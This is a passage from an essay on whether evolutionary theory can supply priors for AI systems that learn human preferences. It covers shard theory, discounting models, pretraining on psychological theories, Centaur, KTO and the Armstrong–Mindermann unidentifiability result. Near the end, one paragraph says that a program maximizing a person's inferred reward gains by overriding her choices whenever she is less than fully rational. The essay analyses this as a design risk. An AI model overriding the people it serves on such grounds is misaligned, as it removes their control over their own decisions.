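Researchers also dispute what genes could build into a brain. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can attach rewards to sensory signals because the nerve cells that carry them are in predictable places. For example, genes could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina. But a person learns concepts such as death, family and social status, and the cells that encode them differ from one brain to the next. Turner concludes that genes cannot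 specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes her afraid.

Genes might reach concepts more easily if everyone's concepts formed in roughly the same place in the brain. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind organize themselves very differently, yet blind people still care about others. Turner put the chance that genes directly reach several such concepts at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

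Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which holds that people learn their values as responses to particular contexts, starting from simple inborn rewards. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized the theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022) as close to a blank-slate view. Miller argues that genes build slightly different brains, and the variants that work better become more common. This process doesn't require genes to locate a concept in a finished brain. If genes had to locate a finished structure to shape it, Miller adds, they could not build a spine or a heart either.

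Miller also cites a review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. For many behavioural traits, heritability rises between childhood and adulthood, whereas Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall as learning accumulates.

In their reply to *The heritability of human values*, Turner and Pope said their theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict any particular heritability. Their rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that heritability may rise with age because people with similar inborn rewards gradually find their way to similar lives and opinions. For example, a child disposed towards authoritarian politics cannot hold authoritarian views before hearing of them.

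This reply explains the twin evidence well. If genes make company more rewarding to some people than to others, people will learn to value different things, and identical twins will learn to value similar things, without any gene having to refer to friendship. The comparison with the spine is weaker, because the spine develops in a predictable place and the concept of death may not.

But Turner's argument does not rule out specific evolved values. One commenter on Turner's essay points to imprinting, in which a simple inborn detector picks out something roughly like a parent for long enough that a young animal learns to recognize its actual parent. Miller notes that genes can also rely on regular features of the world that every child will encounter. Selection could produce a concern with kin or status in nearly everyone through such indirect routes.

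The dispute affects the form a prior should take. People cannot detect genetic relatedness directly, so their concern for relatives probably depends on cues such as growing up together. A learner that used Hamilton's rule should therefore predict that a woman will care about an adopted sister she grew up with much as she would about a biological one, and less about a biological sister she first met at forty. Similarly, Pope argues that selection could not have made people value inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own, because no ancestor had the concept. This argument favours the version of Rayo and Robson's utility function that leaves fitness out.

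Pope also argues that once we know a person's learning process, inborn rewards and environment, her evolutionary history adds nothing to our knowledge of her values. Reward learners have no detailed information about any of these, so evolutionary history can still help, but direct measurements should replace it as they become available.

### How wide the prior should be

The evidence supports a fairly narrow prior for some general patterns of choice and a wide prior for how strong those patterns are in any individual. Knowing a user's country would reduce the standard deviation of a prediction about her patience by only about 7%. A genetic score that explains 1.6% of the variation in risk tolerance would reduce the standard deviation of a prediction about that trait by less than 1%.

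Survey data can set the width of the prior, but the learner should first remove measurement error. If 40% of the measured variance is noise, the true standard deviation is about 77% of the measured one. The learner should also let the prior's average shift for a new population, particularly one unlike those surveyed.

The demographic models' range of 2 to 7% a year for pure time preference describes uncertainty about an average, and individual users will differ more. For example, a prior on the logarithm of the discount rate could have its median at 5.5% and 95% of its probability between 1 and 30%. A narrower prior, with 95% of its probability between 2 and 7%, would make a rate of 20% about 100,000 times less likely than the wider prior does. The learner would need about a dozen choices, each raising the odds of the 20% rate by a factor of 2.7, to make up the difference.

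## Whether such priors improve predictions of choice

The most modest claim for evolutionary priors is that they improve predictions of choice. Researchers can test this by comparing programs that start with and without such priors. Evolutionary derivations describe what selection would have favoured in ancestral populations, so a designer first has to turn them into probabilities about living individuals.

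### From a derivation to a prior

The designer first chooses a family of formulas. In the demographic models of discounting, a benefit t years away keeps a share exp(−ρt) of its value, so the learner estimates only one number per person, the rate ρ. This is already a strong assumption. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that the best-fitting rule from a restricted family always has that family's structure. A learner limited to exponential curves will fit one even if the person discounts hyperbolically.

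In the demographic models, the average rate is between about 2 and 7% a year, which suggests a prior centred on 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. But individuals vary more than averages do, and averages differ between populations. A realistic prior therefore has two levels, one for the average rate in a group and one for how much individuals differ from it.

Suppose individuals in a group differ from its average with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the program gets four noisy estimates of each user's rate, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. About ten users then provide as much information about the group's average as the theory did. After 100 users, the data have 91% of the weight, so the theory matters mainly for the first few users from an unfamiliar group.

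The designer also has to allow for the theory being wrong. A simple way is to give the theory's distribution, say, 90% probability and spread the other 10% over a much wider range of rates.

### When the pull towards theory helps

To see what this allowance is worth, consider a program without it. It applies the prior directly to one person, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Its observations of her rate average 25%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. If all the distributions are normal, the prior counts for as much as (10/2)² = 25 observations, and after n observations the program's estimate is

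(25 × 5% + n × 25%) / (25 + n)

This gives about 8% after 4 observations, 15% after 25 and 21% after 100.

Whether the pull is an improvement depends on her true rate. It reduces the expected squared error, compared with simply averaging the observations, if the true rate's squared distance from 5% is less than

2 × 2² + 10²/n

With four observations the limit is 33, so the prior helps anyone whose true rate is within 5.7 points of 5%. It lowers the typical error from 5 points to 1.9 for someone whose rate is 7%, but raises it from 5 points to 17 for someone at 25%. After 100 observations the prior helps only people within 3 points of 5%, but it adds less error for the others. For someone at 25%, it raises the typical error from 1 point to 4.

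The 10% allowance prevents most of this harm because the program mostly ignores the theory for people who don't roughly fit it. If the wider distribution has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 15 points, four observations that average 25% reduce the probability of the theory's distribution from 90% to 3%, and the estimate is 23.5%. Four observations that average 8% raise that probability to 96% instead, and the estimate is 5.5%, almost the same as without the allowance.

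A program with many users can also learn how strongly to pull its estimates toward a theory, an approach called empirical Bayes. Fessler and Kasy, in *How to Use Economic Theory to Improve Estimators*, use theories this way in studies of wages and consumer demand. Their estimates do well when a theory is approximately right and no worse than ordinary estimates when it is wrong. In slides on the same work, Kasy (2018) argues that most economic theories are only approximately correct. A statistical test will therefore always reject them if the sample is large enough, and a researcher who imposes them anyway will get the wrong answer however much data there is.

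In the discounting example, noise alone gives the average of a user's four observations a variance of 25. If users' averages have a mean squared distance of 29 from the theory's 5%, the remaining 4 must come from real differences between users, so the prior's standard deviation should be 2 points. If the mean squared distance is 225, the real differences have a variance of 200, and the program should estimate 23% for the user whose observations average 25%. Setting the prior's width from users' data protects users on average, but not the first ones, because the program needs their data to set it.

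A prior on one parameter can also make predictions worse when the choice model leaves out something else that affects choice. Suppose a program assigns a discount rate of 5% a year to the woman who always prefers 50 dollars now to 60 in a month, and considers no other reason for her choices. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts that she will take the 50 dollars only 27% of the time, which is less accurate than a coin toss.

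### Pretraining on a psychological theory

Neural networks have thousands of weights, none of which stands for a discount rate or an attitude to risk, so a designer can't directly set a prior's centre and width. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) instead used simulated choices in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, an early large test of priors from psychological theory. They generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used an existing theory to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it further on a small set of real choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned.

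The theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It supposes that a person compares the gambles' average payoffs and adds the results of a few imagined outcomes. Some of these are biased, because the person may assume the worst, treat every outcome as equally likely, consider only whether the result is a gain or a loss, or try to avoid immediate regret. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes how the BEAST program simulates 4,000 such people with different tendencies and counts their choices.

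Bourgin and colleagues tested the network on the 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles. They measured the gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble, squared it and averaged over the problems. The pretrained network had an error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0070 for the best earlier method and 0.0099 for BEAST itself. The typical gap was 7.3 percentage points for the network and 8.4 for the best earlier method. Standard machine-learning methods given only the payoffs and probabilities had errors of at least 0.055, a typical gap of at least 23 points.

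Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's measured accuracy varied a lot even between samples of 210 problems, and the competition's test set was smaller still. They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles. When trained on 1% of the training data, about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for the same kind of network without pretraining. When trained on 4%, it did slightly better than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on all the data.

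The advantage shrank to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. Pretraining still shortened training, but it no longer made a meaningful difference to the predictions.

These results are good evidence that a prior about people can replace a lot of data. They are weaker evidence for an evolutionary prior, because BEAST draws on choice experiments. Its designers built it to reproduce known departures from expected utility, and they fitted the range of its simulated tendencies to the 2015 competition's training problems. Bourgin and colleagues also drew the choices13k problems from the same space as the simulated ones. An evolutionary prior derived from births and deaths would have none of these advantages.

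Bourgin and colleagues ask whether a simpler theory, such as expected utility, would work for simulating choices. An answer would be more informative about evolutionary priors than results with BEAST, since selection favours expected utility when each person's risk is separate. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the method to gambles described in words, but its 20,000 simulated choices again come from BEAST.

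### Combining theory with data

Designers can also give a theory's components to a machine-learning method as extra inputs. In the 2015 competition, a random forest given only payoffs and probabilities had an error of 0.061. With inputs derived from BEAST, its error fell to 0.0087. BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 competition, combines such inputs with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Bourgin and colleagues report an error of 0.0057 for the winning entry, compared with 0.0070 for BEAST and 0.0048 for their own pretrained network.

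The choice of theory matters as much as the method. Variants of prospect theory had dominated research on risky choice for decades, but none reached the top ten in the 2015 competition. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* cites the competition as evidence that a research community can hold on to restrictive assumptions long after better ones are available. Designers of an evolutionary prior would risk the same mistake if they judged it by how well it fits the theories they already accept.

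Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 choice problems to find out which theoretical assumptions limit predictive accuracy. They let a neural network learn the best utility function while keeping the rest of expected utility theory. The learned curve flattened as payoffs rose, much as theorists had proposed, and the model predicted which gamble most people preferred on 81.4% of problems. Also learning a distortion of probabilities, as in prospect theory, raised this to 82.3%. A network without these constraints reached 84.8%.

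Most of the remaining gain came from letting an outcome's value depend on the other outcomes in both gambles. Peterson and colleagues then built the mixture of classic theories that matches the unconstrained network. It switches between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. The highest outcome, the lowest outcome and how much the outcomes vary best predict which utility function it uses.

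We would expect roughly this from adaptive utility, since a person who rescales to the current range of outcomes must respond to its limits. But many theories in which people compare options imply something similar. A sharper test would give two groups the same pair of gambles after different recent experiences. Adaptive utility implies that their choices will differ, while a model whose only inputs are the two gambles must make the same prediction for both groups.

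*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) replaces utility functions with twelve simple rules, such as choosing the gamble with the better most likely payoff or avoiding the larger possible regret. The features of each pair of gambles determine how much weight each rule gets. On choices13k, the model's error is 0.0117, almost as low as the 0.0114 of Peterson and colleagues' mixture. It also does well on data from the earlier competitions, where the mixture becomes much less accurate.

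About half the weight in Seror's model goes to rules that ignore the gambles and pick the left or right side of the screen, so online participants apparently often paid little attention. A prior fitted to choices13k would therefore predict some of the same inattention in a user deciding about her pension.

A prior for the average person also leaves out some regularities in individuals. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, studied 686 people who each made at least 400 choices. For 53% of them, a few simple rules accounted for more of the choices than BEAST implies they should, even allowing for the randomness built into BEAST. This percentage depends on the method. In the same test, 62% of people departed from cumulative prospect theory, but only 23% did when Seror also allowed for chance differences in the problems each person received.

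### Centaur and its critics

More recent models learn from many kinds of experiment at once. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. Binz and colleagues also report that it generalized to new cover stories, modified tasks and new domains. The training data take the place of the prior, so a designer can start from Centaur without committing to any theory of choice.

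Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, which would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which people make two choices in a row. Some participants plan ahead, and others mostly repeat choices that were rewarded before. Centaur reproduces this mixture but has no explicit mechanism for planning. These objections to Centaur as an explanation don't undermine its predictions. They matter more for a learner that has to separate what people want from how they choose, because accurate predictions can't do that.

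Several researchers also suspected that such models predict choices mainly by continuing patterns in a participant's earlier answers. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training smaller models on Centaur's data. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When they also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance, which means they use the content of the task.

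Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. All fourteen of their models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best language model without this training, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Each doubling of participants brought a smaller improvement than the one before, so more people doing the same tasks would add little.

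The choice of starting model also matters for designers who want to use a language model as a prior. Oh and Gobet started from models that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, because a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models' behaviour less like people's.

### Prospect theory in a training loss

Psychological theory has also influenced how developers train language models on human feedback. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer instead of a comparison between two. It assigns each answer a reward r, the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is to write that answer than the original model was. It then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of the average reward across answers.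 The value of a good answer is

λ / (1 + exp(−β(r − z)))

For a bad answer, r and z swap places. As in prospect theory, the curve is S-shaped around a reference point, and a larger λ for bad answers can represent a stronger dislike of losses. Because the curve is flat at both ends, answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. With β = 1, an answer 4 units away has about a fourteenth as much influence as one at the reference point.

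Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This comparison measured the quality of the models' answers, not whether the curve predicts how annotators judge them. A curve that flattens at the extremes could help simply because it limits the effect of mislabelled answers. KTO's success is therefore poor evidence that prospect theory is a good prior for human choices, and has even less bearing on evolutionary theory.

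### Whether choice data make evolutionary theory redundant

People's choices today reflect whatever effect natural selection had on human impatience, so a learner could use survey data instead of evolutionary theory. Suppose a survey measures the discount rates of 10,000 people and finds a standard deviation of 10 points. It determines the population's average to within about 0.1 points. If a designer combines this result with a theoretical estimate that is uncertain by 2 points, the theory gets about 0.25% of the weight. The theory therefore adds almost nothing, and the designer should believe the survey if the two disagree. Centaur's training data already include choices about delayed payments from the 61-country study of discounting.

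This argument is convincing for situations that resemble the survey, but theory has a better record in unfamiliar ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared how well expected utility, prospect theory and two flexible machine-learning methods predict the sure amount of money that people treat as equal to a lottery. The flexible methods did slightly better when trained and tested on the same group of participants, but the economic theories were more reliable when trained on some groups and tested on others. In the latter case, prospect theory's error was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable error, while a random forest's ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times.

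The groups had often faced different lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same ones, the difference between the methods nearly disappeared. So the economic theories helped predict choices in new lotteries, but not the choices of new people. An evolutionary prior may likewise help a program more when its user faces an unfamiliar decision than when a new user faces a familiar one.

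Evolutionary theory identifies gaps in the data, such as shared risk. In choices13k, a separate draw determines each participant's reward. Ten million more such choices would not show whether people become more cautious when everyone wins or loses together. The evolutionary models give a learner a reason to treat shared draws as a separate case before it has any data on them.

A prior has the most influence where there are no data to correct it, so its mistakes do the most harm there. A learner that took the size of the effect from Robson and Samuelson's model of births would have predicted far more caution about shared risks than Oprea and Robalino found in their laser experiment. A prior that specified only the direction of the effect would have been right. Once the experiment exists, its result can replace the theory in predicting similar decisions.

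Theory may remain useful for longer in predicting how one person's choices in different areas are related. Oh and Gobet note that no participant in Centaur's dataset, or in its larger successor, appears in more than one experiment. Researchers therefore can't use these data to test whether someone who distrusts her employer's promises also neglects her pension, a question on which hazard models of discounting make a prediction.

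Bourgin and colleagues, Seror, and Andrews and colleagues all tested theories of how people choose, not theories of why selection would have made them choose that way. A direct test of an evolutionary prior would need at least three programs with the same choice model. The first would start with a broad prior, the second with a prior based on surveys, and the third with the survey prior plus structure from evolutionary theory, such as a separate hazard for each payer. Each would learn from the same five or ten choices per person, then predict that person's choices in situations the surveys did not cover, such as when a bank guarantees the payment. The important comparison is between the second and third programs, because the third could beat the first just by using the survey prior.

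## Separating what people want from how they choose

To find out whether the woman wants the 50 dollars now or is giving in to temptation, a learner has to decide how much of her behaviour to explain with a reward function and how much with a choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine this division. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

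### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation is useless. They call their model of how the person chooses a planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the evidence if together they produce what the person does. Since a planner can be irrational in any way, every reward function is compatible with the evidence when paired with some planner.

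The woman could be a perfect maximiser, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. She could be indifferent, with a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that lists what she does in each situation. Or she could be a perfect minimiser, who gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and always picks the lowest reward available.

These explanations fit her behaviour equally well, but a program that assumed she was a maximiser would never try to improve on her choices. If it assumed she was indifferent, it would have no reason to help her, and if it assumed she was a minimiser, it would try to stop whatever she does. Whatever the program decides, some reward function makes its regret, the reward it fails to obtain, at least half the largest regret possible.

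The Boltzmann model rules out the minimiser, but a learner that assumes it can still mistake lapses for wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under this model, using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward always fits the choices. If the woman takes the 50 dollars 73% of the time, taking them gets a reward of ln 0.73 = −0.31 and waiting gets ln 0.27 = −1.31. The difference is 1 regardless of why she takes the money. Fixing the reward of a reference action selects a single reward function, but it may not be hers if she doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

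### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. Every compatible pair of planner and reward function also reproduces her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than that. The maximiser, the indifferent agent and the minimiser can each be written as this program plus a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

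A believable explanation of a person's behaviour has to state how large each of their biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To treat this as a bias, the learner needs a figure for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't contain this information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. When researchers asked about the Allais problem, for example, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If it takes 100 bits to specify such judgements, the prior odds against the believable explanation are about 10³⁰ to 1.

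They call this last step a conjecture, and a program's length also depends on the programming language. The result about opposite rewards is firmer. Any believable explanation can be turned into another by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. This takes two short instructions and doesn't change what the person does. A learner therefore can't use a simplicity prior to determine even whether the woman wants more money or less.

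### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants and when she is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. For example, most people would assume that a man who locks his savings away and later tries to break the lock wants the money to stay locked away. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption when a learner uses it to infer wants, since it implies that people usually do what they value most.

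Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help an observer infer what they want. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and called because she wants to win. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and called because she wants to flatter him. The call is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different. To learn her preferences from that calculation, an observer has to know which part of it represents winning, and this is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

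### Whether evolution can supply the assumption

Fitness alone does not identify the right explanation either. Selection acts on what animals do, so an animal that maximizes a reward leaves as many descendants as one that behaves identically by minimizing the opposite reward. Evidence from the brain, such as the dopamine responses that followed utility in Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys, could distinguish the two. But researchers would first have to show that these responses represent what the monkey wants, which is the same problem as with Alice's calculation.

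A more promising argument starts from what a mechanism is for. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that the pull towards an early reward evolved because rewards such as berries sometimes arrive ahead of time. Applied to the woman and her 50 dollars, the argument would be:

1. Natural selection built the pull towards rewards that are nearly within reach.
2. The pull spread because it brought ancestors more food when rewards could arrive early.
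3. What the pull was for, getting more in total, is what she wants.
4. When the payment dates are fixed, the pull brings her less.
5. Taking the 50 dollars is therefore an error by her own standards and belongs in the choice model.

The first two premises are historical claims. The pigeon experiments are consistent with them but don't rule out another origin for the pull. The third premise is a normative assumption, and evolutionary biology gives no support for it. The savings program can check the fourth by reading the payment terms.

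What a person wants can differ from the purpose of the mechanism behind it. Sexual desire spread by producing children, but that doesn't make contraception a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar proposal, to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments. They accept that this could in theory provide priors for planners, but object that it would be extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

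The argument could instead use a more immediate purpose, such as food, but evolutionary theory gives no reason to choose one purpose over the others. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to calories, which kept them alive and so allowed them to have children. Someone who orders a diet soda wants the sweetness without the calories, but a program that took calories to be the purpose would bring her a sugary one.

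Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* that facts can show that someone who buys sugary drinks has false beliefs about the health risks. But if she understands all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact can prove that she has the wrong objective. This would include facts about how her sweet tooth evolved.

The argument works better if the third premise comes from the person. Suppose the woman chose to put money in an account that stays locked until Christmas, and the designer assumes that this choice shows what she wants. Dasgupta and Maskin's evolutionary model then helps the program predict where else the same pull will mislead her, such as in other payments with fixed dates. The assumption about which of her choices to trust still comes from the designer.

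### How the program's advice changes

Evolutionary accounts of discounting differ in where they place it. The demographic models put impatience in the reward function, Sozou's model of unknown hazards puts it in beliefs, and the pull toward earlier rewards in Dasgupta and Maskin's model belongs in the choice model when dates are fixed. The program should therefore respond differently depending on why the woman chooses 50 dollars now over 60 dollars later. If she cares less about later money, it should get her the 50 dollars now and put less into her pension. If she doubts the payer, it should have a bank guarantee the 60 dollars and ask her again. If she is giving in to a pull, it should offer her an account that stays locked for a month. The guarantee also tests whether she doubts the payer, but the program has no similar test to distinguish caring less about later money from giving in to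 a pull.

The S-shaped utility function in the model of adaptive thresholds raises the same problem for gambles. In the earlier example, a person valued an even chance of 5 or 9 dollars at 6.39. Suppose she can have 6.50 for sure instead, and a program is choosing for her. If the S-shape is part of her reward function, the program should take the 6.50. If it only reflects how coarsely she perceives value, the program should take the gamble, which pays 50 cents more on average. If she thinks the 5 is more likely than the 9, the program should show her the odds and let her decide. Under the threshold model, the S-shape seems to belong in the choice model, because a program that can compare exact amounts doesn't need thresholds. But if her enjoyment of money is also S-shaped, she may want the 6.50.

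A program's advice about work depends on how it interprets a user's concern for status. Suppose a user prefers a $50,000 job where she earns more than her colleagues to a $55,000 job where she earns less than they do. If the program puts rank in her reward function, it should help her get the lower-paid job. If it treats the comparison as a reflex that distorts her choice, it should recommend the higher-paid job and perhaps leave out what colleagues earn. She may also believe that a firm that pays her less than her colleagues will never promote her, in which case the program should look up the firm's record on promotions. A program that put rank in every user's reward function might help them all buy more expensive cars, although their average rank would stay the same.

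Aversion to shared risk serves an evolutionary purpose especially far from anything a person is likely to want. It spread because it helped a whole type to multiply, without improving any individual's own chances. Suppose a program could move a million users into one cheap fund. If their reward functions include a dislike of shared losses, the program should keep them in different funds even at a higher cost. If the dislike is a leftover rule of thumb, the program should choose the cheap fund. Some users may instead fear losing their jobs in the same recession that lowers the fund's value. For them, the program should look for investments that do well when their employers do badly.

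These decisions also affect how much control the program takes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program that maximizes a person's inferred reward gains by overriding her choices whenever she is less than fully rational. The more of her behaviour a designer attributes to the choice model, the more often overriding her will increase the inferred reward. If the designer includes real mistakes in the reward function, the program will help her make them. Deciding which outcome is worse also requires a normative assumption.

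### The unused gym membership

Skalse and Abate's gym example shows that discounting can leave the reward ambiguous even when the learner knows a person's exact discount curve. At the start, the person's plan to join a gym (a reward of −1), exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits (30) is worth 1 to her. But once she has paid the fee, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −1, while going home is worth 0.

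Her behavior depends on how she handles this change. Skalse and Abate call a person resolute if she sticks to her original plan, so she joins and exercises. A naive person joins because she expects to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join. She would give up almost 1 unit of reward at the start for a way to bind herself to the plan. The naive person wouldn't give up any, because she already expects to exercise.

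A designer advising someone whose preferences reverse over time might use exponential discounting, which never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that the person's behaviour may not be enough to find the best plan by that standard. For any reward function, another produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. This holds in any finite task where at least one choice affects what happens next, unless the person's discount curve and the exponential one reduce a reward's value by the same proportion over the first step. In the gym example, the first step halves the value.

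A second person might discount at 1/(1 + t), as the naive person does, but get no benefit from exercise. She mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and enjoys signing up (+1). For both people, joining is worth 1 more than staying at home, and after joining, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 therefore predicts that both join 73% of the time and, after joining, exercise 27% of the time. But if each step of delay reduces a reward by only 10%, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 to the naive person, who needs help to exercise. The second person does best to join and go home, which is worth 1, compared with 0.1 if she also exercises.

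A different question can distinguish these two people. If the program asks them one step ahead whether to book a session they can't cancel, the session is worth 2 to the naive person and −0.5 to the other, so they accept 88% and 38% of the time. But adding this question creates a larger task, to which Skalse and Abate's result also applies. The designer also still has to justify using exponential discounting to advise the naive person, who doesn't discount that way.

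### Whether caution about gambles is a mistake

Another way to look for errors is to run experiments that remove the feature a preference is supposed to be about. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. As a lottery, the set pays the contents of one box picked at random. As a "mirror" of the lottery, it pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values the mirror at a different amount is making a mistake.

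People typically overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and do the reverse with losses. Oprea found this pattern in the mirrors too, about 97% as strong as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although no one could lose money on a mirror except by mistake. The standard departures from average value appeared in mirrors for 82% of participants, and in lotteries alone for only 14%. When the participants were students and the payments were five times as large, the pattern for gains and losses was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value.

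Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied that the results still hold on average among participants who made no such errors, and that the critics overestimate how many people were confused.

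Bernheim and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The amounts were set so that someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it 74% of the time. Participants also filled in a table of the possible payments and their odds. Those who did so correctly chose the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misreading the gamble doesn't explain the caution. In riskless versions of the tasks, the people who made similar choices were mostly those who had misunderstood the tasks.

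A comparison of methods for detecting mistakes also found that they contradict one another. Comparing people's choices with riskless tasks suggests that caution is a mistake, whereas their confidence in those choices suggests that the mistake is a lack of caution. Confidence is hard to interpret, though, because people often said they were unsure when they only meant that the gamble might turn out badly. The tables of payments and odds are more reliable but did not reveal many of the objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks.

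The new experiments do not refute Oprea's, because they studied caution about small gambles and not the reversals between gains and losses. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a learner should estimate the effect of complexity for each user. Suppose someone values the lottery at $18 and its mirror at $20, knowing that the mirror carries no risk. The learner could then attribute $2.50 of the $4.50 shortfall from $22.50 to the difficulty of the task and the remaining $2 to a dislike of risk. This assumes that a person would rather have $22.50 for certain than $20, a normative assumption that hardly anyone would dispute.

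The results also bear on evolutionary explanations of caution. In Netzer and colleagues' model of noisy impressions, people undervalue gambles because they average their impressions of the outcomes before converting them into an amount, and the same mistake would make them undervalue a mirror. If their caution came only from the diminishing value of extra food or money, they would value the mirror correctly.

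### How errors in the choice model distort rewards

Any choice model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the effect can be large when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. However small the gap between a person's true behaviour and the assumed model, the inferred reward function can have more than half the largest possible squared error. But their proof requires behaviour that departs from the model at exactly the actions in the learner's data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

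They also found conditions under which small errors stay small. The main one implies that when the reward for chocolate rises, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla. Under these conditions

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the choice model

The constant c is larger when a person's choices respond more sharply to rewards. Halving the model's average error lowers the upper limit on the typical reward error by about 30%. In simple simulated worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, modest biases, including one based on real human play, did not produce large reward errors.

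This is encouraging for designers who already have a roughly correct choice model, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single true reward function. They also measure the model's error by comparing its predictions with what people do given their true rewards, and a designer who sees only behaviour doesn't know those rewards.

Even a small error in the reward can reverse the program's advice. Suppose the woman values waiting for the 60 dollars 0.1 more than taking the 50, but the pull of immediate cash adds 0.2 to the 50 when she chooses. A learner that leaves out this pull will conclude that she slightly prefers the 50.

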